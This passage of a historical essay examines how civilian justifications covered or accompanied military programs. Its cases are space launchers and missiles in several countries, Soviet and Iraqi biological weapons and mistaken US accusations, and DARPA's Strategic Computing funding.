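| Propellant | Can be very cold liquids loaded shortly before launch | Should be solid, or a liquid that can stay in the tanks |
| Launch site | A fixed pad that anyone can watch | A truck, submarine or hardened silo |
| Upper stages | Often burn gently for a long time | Usually burn hard and briefly |
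| Readiness | Can wait days for good weather | Must work at short notice |

The re-entry vehicle, which protects the warhead on its way down, is the largest missing piece. At 7 kilometers per second, each kilogram of the vehicle has about six times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT, and the air turns much of that energy into heat. A space program can learn something about re-entry by bringing back capsules, as CORONA did. But a capsule slows down high in the atmosphere and drifts under a parachute, whereas a warhead has to fall quickly and accurately.

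Von Braun's Jupiter-C shows how close the military and scientific uses of a rocket can be. The Army built it to test nose cones for a missile, and in August 1957 one nose cone came back intact after a 1,330-mile flight. Five months later, the same type of rocket, with a working fourth stage, launched the satellite Explorer 1.

### India and Japan

India used a satellite launcher to develop a missile, which is less common than the reverse. Its space agency launched the 35-kilogram Rohini satellite in July 1980 on the SLV-3, a rocket with four solid-fuel stages. The project's director, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, moved to the country's defense research organization in 1982 and took charge of its missile program. In May 1989 the organization tested the Agni missile, whose first stage came from the SLV-3.

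The launcher supplied only part of what Agni needed. Agni's second stage came from a short-range military missile and burned liquid fuel, and its designers also had to develop a heat shield for re-entry. The government called the rocket a "technology demonstrator", which put off the question of whether it was a weapon. India did not test Agni-II, which had two solid-fuel stages and could fly from a mobile launcher, until April 1999, almost 19 years after the SLV-3 first reached orbit. Money and politics account for part of the delay.

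The SLV-3 is probably best described as a civilian rocket that was later converted to military use. India went on to build a large civilian space program with satellites for weather, broadcasting and mapping, far more than it would have needed to disguise work on one missile stage. But its leaders could see the military option early. Sarkar notes in a history of the nuclear program that India was acquiring rocket technology with missile uses before the 1974 nuclear test.

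The main exporters of missile technology responded to such cases by controlling rockets according to their capability, whatever their stated purpose. Their Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, applies its strictest controls to any complete rocket able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, including satellite launchers. This approach can also restrict technology with little military value. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for buying Russian engines that burned liquid hydrogen, which is very poorly suited to missiles because it is extremely cold and hard to store.

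Japan had better solid-fuel launchers than India but never built a missile force from them. It launched its first satellite in February 1970 on a small solid-fuel rocket with very little guidance, partly because politicians who opposed rearmament thought guidance technology looked too much like missile work. The M-V, which flew from 1997 to 2006, could lift about 1.8 tons into low orbit and was larger than most intercontinental missiles. One M-V launched the Hayabusa probe, whose capsule survived reentry at about 12 kilometers per second when it returned from an asteroid in 2010.

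Japan therefore had experience with large solid motors, precise guidance and re-entry, which gave it considerable latent capacity. But it retired the M-V because of the rocket's cost and had no successor until Epsilon flew in 2013. A government that valued the rocket mainly as a future missile would probably have tried harder to avoid that gap, although Epsilon did preserve many of the skills. When Japan decided in 2022 to acquire weapons that could strike targets in other countries, it chose cruise missiles and gliding weapons rather than adapting its space launchers.

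A foreign observer studying only the M-V rocket would have learned how quickly Japan might build a missile, but almost nothing about whether it wanted one. Japan's restraint cannot come from a lack of rockets. The country relies on American nuclear protection, has long renounced nuclear weapons and faces strong public opposition to them.

### North Korea

North Korea announced its Unha rockets as satellite launchers. Unha-2 failed in 2009, but Unha-3 put the country's first satellite into orbit in December 2012. South Korea's navy recovered parts of the first stage from the sea. Investigators found a cluster of four engines of the type used in the Nodong missile, and traces of nitric acid, a storable oxidizer that modern space launchers rarely use.

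The debris showed that Unha came from a missile program, but the complete rocket was poorly suited to war. Crews had to assemble it on a fixed tower, where satellites could watch them for days, and its upper stage burned slowly, which suits reaching orbit better than delivering a heavy warhead. The first intercontinental missiles North Korea tested, in July 2017, had a different main engine and traveled on a truck. Unha probably gave its engineers experience with staging and guidance but was not an early version of those missiles.

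Five years later, North Korea used a satellite program much more like a cover story. It said two launches in February and March 2022 had tested equipment for a reconnaissance satellite. The United States concluded that both had tested parts of a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-17. The rockets flew well short of full range and put nothing in orbit.

In November 2023 North Korea put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit and openly described it as military. The next attempt, in May 2024, exploded soon after launch. State media said the rocket had a new engine that burned liquid oxygen and petroleum fuel. Liquid oxygen boils away, which makes a missile slow to prepare, so the choice of propellant is some evidence that the engine was meant for space launch.

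The UN Security Council tried to make the stated purpose of North Korea's launches irrelevant. After the country's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council ordered it in Resolution 1718 to suspend all activity related to ballistic missiles. North Korea argued that a satellite launch was not ballistic missile activity. The Council therefore prohibited any launch using ballistic missile technology in Resolution 1874 of 2009, and made clear in Resolution 2270 of 2016 that other countries could not help with such launches even if North Korea called them space launches.

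North Korea replies, correctly, that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use space. That freedom grew out of the principle the Eisenhower administration wanted to establish. But UN members have also agreed to obey the Security Council's binding decisions, and the UN Charter gives those obligations priority over other treaties. The stronger complaint is that the ban is unfair, since the Council has never applied one like it to Japan or India. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council called on them to stop developing nuclear-capable missiles but did not forbid them to launch satellites.

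The ban on North Korea has no expiry date, and any permanent member of the Council can veto its repeal. Enforcement has weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and its leaders have offered North Korea help with satellites.

### Iran

Iran has two main groups of launchers, run by different organizations. Its space agency uses the Simorgh, a large liquid-fuel rocket whose first stage has four engines related to the one in the Shahab-3 missile. After several failures, Simorgh put three small satellites into orbit in January 2024. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, revealed their own launcher, Qased, in April 2020 when they used it to orbit a military satellite.

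Simorgh can lift more, but Qased is better evidence of military capacity. Simorgh needs a large fixed pad and takes a long time to fuel. Qased is smaller and can fly from a mobile launcher, and its second stage burns solid fuel. The Guards later introduced the Qaem-100, which uses solid fuel in every stage. A missile designer would want mobility and solid fuel, though solid rockets are also a sensible way to launch small satellites, as Japan found.

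None of this amounts to a finished intercontinental missile. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could use its launchers to develop a usable one by 2035 if it decided to, an estimate that leaves time for much further work. Some evidence suggests that Iran is also interested in satellites themselves. In July 2025 it paid for a Russian rocket to launch its Nahid-2 communications satellite, and its own missile engineers learned nothing about rockets from that launch. Four days earlier, Iran had also flown its Qased rocket on a suborbital test.

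The Security Council's rules for Iran have changed with the wider dispute over its nuclear program. Resolution 1929 of 2010 prohibited activity related to missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, including launches that used the same technology. When the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment, Resolution 2231 replaced this ban with softer wording that only "called upon" Iran to refrain from such activity and applied to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons.

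Iran said that the new wording covered none of its missiles or launchers because it had designed none of them to carry a nuclear warhead. The United States and several European governments answered that a rocket such as Simorgh was inherently capable of carrying one if reconfigured as a missile. Iran's reading depends on the designers' intentions, which outsiders can't easily check, while the American and European reading would cover almost any large launcher. The two sides still disagreed when the clause expired in October 2023.

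In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in Resolution 2231 that let them restore the earlier sanctions without a veto. They say the stricter 2010 ban, which has no expiry date, came back into force on 28 September 2025. If they are right, Iran may not launch even a weather satellite on a Simorgh. Iran, Russia and China reject the restoration as invalid, and on their view no UN restriction on Iran's rockets remains.

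## Biotechnology in the Soviet Union and Iraq

Foreign observers can track a rocket launch and sometimes recover the debris, but biological work happens indoors, and a fermenter looks much the same whatever its owner grows in it. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union hid a huge weapons program inside a civilian biotechnology organization called Biopreparat. Iraq built a weapons plant called Al Hakam in 1988 and later told inspectors that it was an animal-feed factory. The same difficulty can also lead governments to suspect weapons work where there is none. The United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 on weak evidence, and in 2003 it mistook two Iraqi trailers for mobile weapons laboratories.

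### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and that November the United States announced that it was giving up its own. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both from the final text.

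The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, and prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities" that those purposes can't justify. Whether a plant is legal therefore depends on its purpose and how much it produces, but the convention created no inspectorate to check either. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

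From 1987, members exchanged annual declarations about their biological facilities, but nobody verified them. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), the Soviet declarations falsely described a purely defensive program. The convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined violator and could expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

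### How Biopreparat began

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes two decrees. The first, a top-secret decree from 1971, gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The second, from 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. This civilian policy was genuine, and it also gave Biopreparat, which began work the same year, a plausible public reason to exist.

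Biopreparat belonged on paper to the government department for the microbiological industry, and its public work was on medicines and vaccines. Its main purpose was to develop biological weapons and prepare to produce them. Its directors were generals, officially in the reserves. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, founded and funded it, and that the Ministry of Defense and the Military-Industrial Commission ultimately controlled it. He estimates that it cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years, a large sum for biology but modest compared with the cost of nuclear weapons research.

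Davis counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees. He had helped British intelligence question the first important defector from Biopreparat, so he was close to the evidence, but he gives no sources for these figures. Rimmington (2021), in the introduction to a history based partly on Russian archives, gives 30,000 to 40,000 people, with five main military research institutes and five dual-use factories. Some of the difference may come from what each counts, since Davis's 52 sites include workshops and garages.

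Biopreparat's supporters made a different case to the Soviet leadership than the government made to the public. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he argued for modern genetics on military grounds. Zilinskas repeats a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote the standard history of the program, that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and research money.

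If they are right, Ovchinnikov used a reverse justification, much as American senators had when they presented an education bill as a defense measure, although in his case the weapons work was real. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov's influence was vital but that the General Staff made the decision, and one of its generals, Yefim Smirnov, had long believed in biological weapons for their own sake.

### Legends for staff and outsiders

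Biopreparat gave different explanations to different people, which Soviet officials called "legends". The University of Maryland presentation describes three levels of knowledge at its institutes:

- Under the *open legend*, the institute did civilian research. This was the version for local residents and other outsiders.
- Under the *closed legend*, the institute did secret work on defending the country against biological attack.
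- People with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the work was for offensive weapons.

At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance. The closed legend explained things that the open one could not, such as the guards and the dangerous microbes, so an employee who realized the civilian story was false would still have another respectable explanation.

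The number of people who believed either version is hard to establish. Biopreparat scientists have said nobody told them about the convention. Igor Domaradskij, who headed the organization's research council, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former employees have an obvious reason to claim ignorance, whereas Domaradskij's admission reflected badly on him. The clearance list shows who was officially allowed to know, but many more people probably guessed.

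The KGB, the Soviet security service, also told staff that the United States was secretly continuing its own program. American agencies had helped spread this idea. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the American program had continued despite Nixon's announcement. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended that year.

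Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. He reached this view after interviewing former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the program. The University of Maryland presentation adds that no informant had heard of the operation, and that the available Central Committee papers do not mention it. The papers are weak evidence on this point because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

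### How much of Biopreparat was civilian

Biopreparat produced useful medicines, and by 1988 it controlled the Soviet Union's domestic production of vaccines and antibiotics and was dealing with Western drug companies. Yet Davis writes that civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. According to the University of Maryland presentation, the institutes devoted the same share of their activity to civilian work and did it as cover.

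The 15 percent figure seems hard to reconcile with control of a country's antibiotics. It may describe the research institutes better than the factories, which could make civilian products for years while keeping a military role in reserve. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight "mobilization" plants across the whole Soviet program, which could have begun producing weapons material within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. The program built this latent capacity deliberately, and a visitor in peacetime might have seen only ordinary industrial work.

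The civilian purpose of Biopreparat's research institutes was close to a cover story, supported by a little civilian work. Its factories better fit the idea of a dual-purpose program, since patients would have missed their products if they had closed. An outsider who bought medicine from Biopreparat would have had good evidence that its civilian business was real, but would have learned almost nothing about the institutes.

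### How the program came to light

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that he described a biological weapons effort ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. One earlier warning came in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Davis recalls that even after the outbreak, a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous".

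Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet government privately about its biological weapons program from the spring of 1990. According to Leitenberg, their leaders and diplomats had raised it as many as 15 times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. When a Biopreparat official brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, a draft reply to the two governments, Karpov reportedly said that "none of what is written here is true".

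A British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and toured four sites. Their hosts had cleaned the production tanks and stripped some laboratories, and they denied doing any offensive work. The visit helps explain why some governments doubted the value of inspections, because access alone did not produce an admission. But the visitors could compare what they saw with Pasechnik's account, and they were not convinced by the denials.

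Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly acknowledged the offensive program in 1992, under American pressure. That autumn Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat later known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and gave a second detailed account. Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement in September 1992 promising access to Russian military laboratories. But Russian negotiators then demanded equal access to American facilities and long lists of agreed definitions, and the talks ended in 1996 without a visit to the main military sites.

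Two senior defectors, internal party papers and Russian President Yeltsin all confirmed that the program existed. Defectors may exaggerate to make themselves valuable, but Yeltsin's admission was against his government's interest. Much of the detail depends on fewer sources. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions, and that Russia still keeps the program's main records secret.

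Sources disagree about whether the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles ready to carry biological weapons. Davis writes that it had them before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead, and the University of Maryland presentation adds that Alibek had not mentioned one in his debriefings. The disagreement bears on the program's purpose. Without such missiles, the Soviet Union could not have used biological weapons against any part of the United States except Alaska, and its likely targets would have been in Europe and China.

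No one outside Russia knows when the Soviet program ended, or whether all of it did. Western aid helped convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work, under an arrangement that let foreign specialists visit them. The three main Defense Ministry laboratories stayed closed to them. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reported in 2012 that Russia had gone back to denying that an offensive program ever existed.

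### Al Hakam, the "animal-feed" factory

Iraq's program was much smaller. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history by the second of two UN inspection bodies, puts its cost at tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions each for chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq's own figures total roughly $76 million for 1985 to 1990, at a very approximate exchange rate. About $63 million of that was for 1988, when Iraq was building Al Hakam in the desert southwest of Baghdad. The figures exclude free help from several civilian ministries.

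Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, approved funding requests himself, outside the ordinary budget, and nobody except the president could question him. Purchases went through an import office that officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade. A January 1986 directive stated that the office "will be the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, the organization that took over the weapons program in 1987. This is unusually direct evidence of a cover story, since officials wrote it for one another at the time.

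After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors with the right to go anywhere. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes these powers as the result of a military defeat and an unlikely model for later inspections. Iraq destroyed its biological weapons and many of the records in the summer of 1991, before the first biological team arrived in August.

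Iraqi officials told the inspectors that Al Hakam made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, the products the officials showed were professionally made, and there seemed to be no reason to doubt them. The inspectors also visited several vaccine and veterinary plants. They noted equipment with possible military uses but found no conclusive evidence of a link to weapons (United Nations, 2003).

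### Counting the growth medium

The explanation fell apart over *growth medium*, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq admitted importing a great deal of it in 1988 and said that hospitals needed it to diagnose infections. In April 1995 the first inspection body, UNSCOM (1995), compared that claim with how hospitals use the material:

| | Iraqi hospitals | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
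| Quantity | Less than 200 kilograms a year in the whole country | Nearly 39,000 kilograms |
| Packaging | Usually 0.1 to 1 kilogram, because an open package soon spoils | Drums of 25 to 100 kilograms |
| Types | Many | A few, not including those hospitals used most |
| Buyer | The Health Ministry's own import division | The import office that served the weapons program |

At 200 kilograms a year, hospitals would have taken about 195 years to use the shipment. The manufacturers guaranteed the medium for four or five years, so hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kilograms, less than 3 percent of the total, before the guarantee ran out. Even if hospitals had used ten times as much each year, about three-quarters of the medium would have expired in storage.

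Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM found evidence of more purchases in large packages in 1989 and 1990. The Health Ministry meanwhile kept placing its normal small orders. A few months after the import office bought two and a quarter tons of two media, the ministry bought a few kilograms of the same media, which would have been odd if the large shipment had been for its hospitals.

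The inspectors found about 22 tons of the imported medium still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tons to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, no medium had gone to Baghdad or any other region without riots. No one had sent replacements to the affected hospitals either, though tons of usable medium remained in the country. Iraq produced documents to support the deliveries but later admitted it had "recreated" the documents.

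This disproved the hospital explanation, but it did not show that anyone had used the medium at Al Hakam. Other evidence pointed to the plant. Its design included expensive safety features for handling infectious material, which a feed factory did not need. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy and could produce no public announcement of it, though it now called the plant one of the largest of its kind in the world. Iraq had also falsified a certificate for a fermenter, telling the supplier that the machine was going to a different site. The false certificate was harder to explain innocently than the secrecy or the costly equipment, because a business making chicken feed had little reason to lie about where it was installing a fermenter.

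UNSCOM reported a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials and used some of them for weapons, but it did not claim to have found any weapons.

### The Iraqi admissions of 1995

The dates in FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* show that UNSCOM was uncovering the program before Hussein Kamel defected, although histories of the inspections often credit his defection with exposing it. UNSCOM reviewed its evidence in autumn 1994, interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government in February 1995. In March Iraq still maintained that ten people had done a little defensive research. On 1 July it admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive program and had produced biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons.

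Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August. Within days Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and acknowledged filled weapons, more agents and more sites. Inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit the plant's real purpose, but it was the defection that led Iraq to disclose the weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in its July account to explain the missing growth medium.

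The UN finished demolishing Al Hakam in 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *IRAQ : U.N. Demolishes Germ Warfare Plant* reported. After the American-led invasion of 2003, several people told the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which was searching for weapons, that the insecticide work there from 1991 had been cover for keeping the equipment. The professionally made products that had reassured early visitors were real but were poor evidence of why Iraq had built the plant.

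After 1995 Iraq still could not document how much it had produced or destroyed, and many officials abroad concluded that it was hiding weapons. UNMOVIC found no evidence that the program had resumed, and neither it nor the Iraq Survey Group found anything to contradict Iraq's claim to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. The drums of growth medium had certainly arrived, and someone had used or discarded their contents, so the missing medium was good evidence about what Iraq had done but much weaker evidence that any weapons still existed in 2003.

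### The Al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed one man. Two weeks earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. American officials said the factory was linked to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the production of a chemical used in nerve gas. The accusation concerned chemical weapons, but it raised the same problem that a medical plant might also have a military purpose.

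The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that it contained the chemical. Al-Shifa was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines for people and animals, and a UN committee had approved a contract for it to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq, but American officials at first said they knew of no medicines coming from the plant. They also did not know that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the factory a few months earlier. The US Treasury froze his money after the strike and released it in 1999 when he sued.

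Officials made the mistake of inferring what a factory was making from a trace of one chemical in the ground nearby. Even if the laboratory was right, the chemical could have come from somewhere else, and with only one sample from one agent, they could not check for contamination or a mix-up. They then treated their own ignorance of the plant's products as a sign that it had none, an error they could have corrected by asking Sudanese pharmacists or the UN.

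An American chemist later found no trace of the chemical at the site. Idris's lawyers had commissioned the tests, and the missiles had already wrecked the building, so the result supports Idris's case but does not settle it. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that President Clinton and his advisers still defended their judgment, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support it.

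The evidence that anyone handled the chemical at Al-Shifa was far too weak to justify the confidence officials expressed, and the factory plainly had a real civilian business. Still, it is impossible to prove that nobody ever handled the chemical there.

### The trailers of 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi engineer in Germany, whom American officials code-named Curveball, told German intelligence officers that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's story to the Security Council in February 2003, though American analysts had not been able to question him properly.

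In April and May 2003, Kurdish and American forces found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes in northern Iraq. In a paper published on 28 May, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called the trailers the strongest evidence so far of a hidden biological program. The next day President George W. Bush told Polish television that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction.

The analysts had tested the trailers and found no trace of biological agents. The equipment also lacked parts that a weapons plant would need, and the analysts supposed that other trailers, not yet found, carried them. Iraqi engineers said the trailers made hydrogen for the weather balloons that artillery crews use, but the analysts dismissed this as a plausible cover story.

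Analysts relied on Curveball's account to identify the equipment on the trailers. The trailers seemed to confirm his account because they resembled what he had described, but they were not independent evidence for it. Without his account, the analysts would have had two sets of tanks and pipes with several possible uses and no sign of the suspected one.

Iraq's earlier lies make the error easier to understand. Its officials had invented an innocent explanation for Al Hakam and forged documents to support it, so the hydrogen explanation deserved careful checking, though not automatic rejection. Engineers could easily check it by examining whether the equipment could produce hydrogen.

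The Pentagon had sent a team of American and British specialists to examine the trailers. They concluded that the trailers were not for biological weapons and sent in their classified report on 27 May, a day before the public paper appeared. The Washington Post revealed this in 2006. After its own examination, ISG (2004) judged that the makers had almost certainly built the equipment only to generate hydrogen, and that using it for biological weapons would have been impractical. In 2011 Curveball told The Guardian that he had made up the story of the mobile laboratories to bring down Saddam Hussein.

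## Defense justifications for civilian computing research

Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly won money for Soviet biology by offering the party leadership weapons. American computer scientists also depended on a military sponsor, although much of what they wanted to build, such as programs that recognize speech, had obvious civilian uses. From 1969 the sponsor needed a military reason for everything it funded, so research with civilian uses was often given a military justification.

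### The Mansfield Amendment

In the 1960s ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for most American research in AI and asked for little explanation. J. C. R. Licklider, who set up its computing office in 1962, argued that AI was a key to better military command-and-control systems, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). But Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell as saying that he and his colleagues told ARPA about their plans only "in sort of general terms".

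The Vietnam War made this arrangement harder to defend. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, written by critics of military research, describes students and scientists confronting colleagues who worked for the Pentagon. Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, argued that civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation should fund general science, rather than the military. His amendment became law in November 1969. As quoted in The Portal Wiki, it required Pentagon-funded research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

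The amendment required projects to be relevant to the military, a test they could pass if someone could describe a convincing military use, although Roland and Shiman describe it as a ban on basic research. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Defense Department kept its own stricter policies, and in 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA.

Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, later said its submissions to Congress on AI had stressed the work's possible impact rather than "the theoretical considerations". He also said the office took on more development work to have a mix of projects it could defend. The amendment therefore changed some of the work as well as how officials described it.

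University researchers did not always help to reword their projects in military terms. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* examines why professors and the Pentagon described the same projects differently. The brochures that defense agencies sent to universities did not ask applicants to explain the military relevance of their research, but agency staff used a separate set of statements to screen projects for military relevance. A professor could thus honestly say that he was doing basic research while a military purpose for it was on file in Washington.

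George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, demanded milestones and practical results, not just reworded justifications. He drastically cut funding for speech research when it missed its targets, and complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the computing office's spending in the early 1970s to 42 percent in the 1980 budget.

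### Selling Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who took over the computing office in 1979, wanted to restore the money for basic research. He had helped to design the protocols that became the foundation of the Internet, and he believed that microchips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year program costing between $648 million and $730 million. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea, but key members of Congress and their aides had told him that he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Kahn and his colleagues rewrote the plan twice:

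| Draft | Foreign rival | Place of military applications |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982, by Kahn | Japan | Mostly left to a later program |
| May 1983, by Kahn at Cooper's urging | The Soviet Union | Three applications, with $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase |
| October 1983, by a team under Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to DARPA | Japan, whose computing program the title echoed | The applications set the requirements for the rest of the research |

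All three drafts covered the same three fields of research, so the reasons for the program changed much more than its technical content.

The final plan had a showcase application for each of the main armed services. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could drive 50 kilometers across country, scout a target and report back. The Air Force would get a computerized assistant to help a pilot with everything from navigation to tactics. The Navy would get a battle management system to estimate the enemy's forces, propose ways to strike them, simulate the results and draft an operations plan.

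These applications were meant to drive advances in the underlying research. The land vehicle, for example, needed an *expert system*, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by applying a large set of rules. The planners estimated that this system would need about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The vehicle's vision system would also need computers hundreds of times faster than those then available.

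Cooper's second argument concerned Japan. In October 1981 the Japanese trade ministry had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with humanlike intelligence. Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still warned Congress about them, and later told Roland and Shiman that he had used the argument "unabashedly". His admission is good evidence because it does him little credit.

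Members of Congress were already worried about Japan. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, reminded Cooper what Japan had done to the American car industry and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million that DARPA wanted for the first year. The armed forces did not want to depend on Japanese chips, but Battista's comparison was commercial. Military need was therefore only part of the program's appeal, even to a defense committee.

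DARPA's managers made the same arguments to computer scientists in a different order. They began with money for research and equipment, then discussed Japan, and ended with the products that the military would eventually receive.

### Were the applications goals or a way to raise money?

Kahn expected general research to lead to useful applications, but thought nobody could say in advance what they would be. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he regarded naming them as something of a fool's errand. Cooper also knew that the research was uncertain, but he wanted it to lead to products and thought Congress would not pay for a larger computing budget without them.

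Roland and Shiman conclude that the program was "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base". The May 1983 budget supports this conclusion, since the applications would have received only about 19 percent of first-phase funding. So does the schedule, which required engineers to start designing the land vehicle and the pilot's assistant before anyone had invented the technology those applications were supposed to use. At a 1985 conference, one participant gave "We've got the money" as the reason the program was already a success.

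Two experienced engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, also doubted the applications. Brooks thought the plan emphasized "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. In Roland and Shiman's view, neither Kahn nor Cooper had listened very carefully to what the services wanted.

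Still, the applications were more than a sales pitch. Cooper set up a separate office for them in November 1984, and large defense contractors such as Martin Marietta worked on them for years. Roland and Shiman's verdict is partly a judgment of how the program turned out, and a program can end up as a pot of money even if its managers sincerely tried to make it something else. Most likely, the applications were real goals for Cooper but mainly a way for Kahn to get his research funded.

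### Critics who took the military aims at their word

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of concern about nuclear war, believed what Cooper said about weapons. Its members warned of "killer robots", expected the land vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked how its computer would recognize friendly soldiers or children in its path. They were more comfortable with Kahn, who talked about general research. Their protests helped the program inside the Pentagon by making its military value more credible.

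Many critics also suspected that the program was a front for the missile defense plan President Reagan had announced in March 1983. Roland and Shiman found no evidence for this, and Cooper did not expect missile defense to work in his lifetime.

The program never produced the robots that the group feared, but the group was right to take the military purpose seriously. By 1990 Strategic Computing included a project to cut the time needed to revise the American plan for nuclear war from 18 months to three days. Other projects analyzed intercepted messages and images for intelligence agencies. Kahn may have cared mostly about general research, but the program was funded on military grounds, so it had military customers with a claim on the results.

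*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) raises a similar concern about more recent funding. It examines the Pentagon's calls for grant applications from AI researchers between 2007 and 2023, and describes this funding as a form of enlistment.

### What Strategic Computing delivered

DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993. It canceled the land vehicle, mainly because computers could process the camera's data but could not interpret it quickly and accurately enough. It also canceled the pilot's assistant, after the project had produced some useful components. The battle management project did better, and by the late 1980s the Navy was using two of its planning systems extensively.

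A logistics program added later helped planners move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that its contribution to the Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the larger program, but they give no calculation to support it.

Some of the general research succeeded as well. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets and found commercial partners. DARPA also helped develop practical *massively parallel* computers, which divide a problem among thousands of processors. But by about 1990 it had given up on machine intelligence as the program's goal and was shifting to faster scientific computers. The program ended quietly in June 1993, and Congress never asked for a full account of what had happened to the applications it had paid for.

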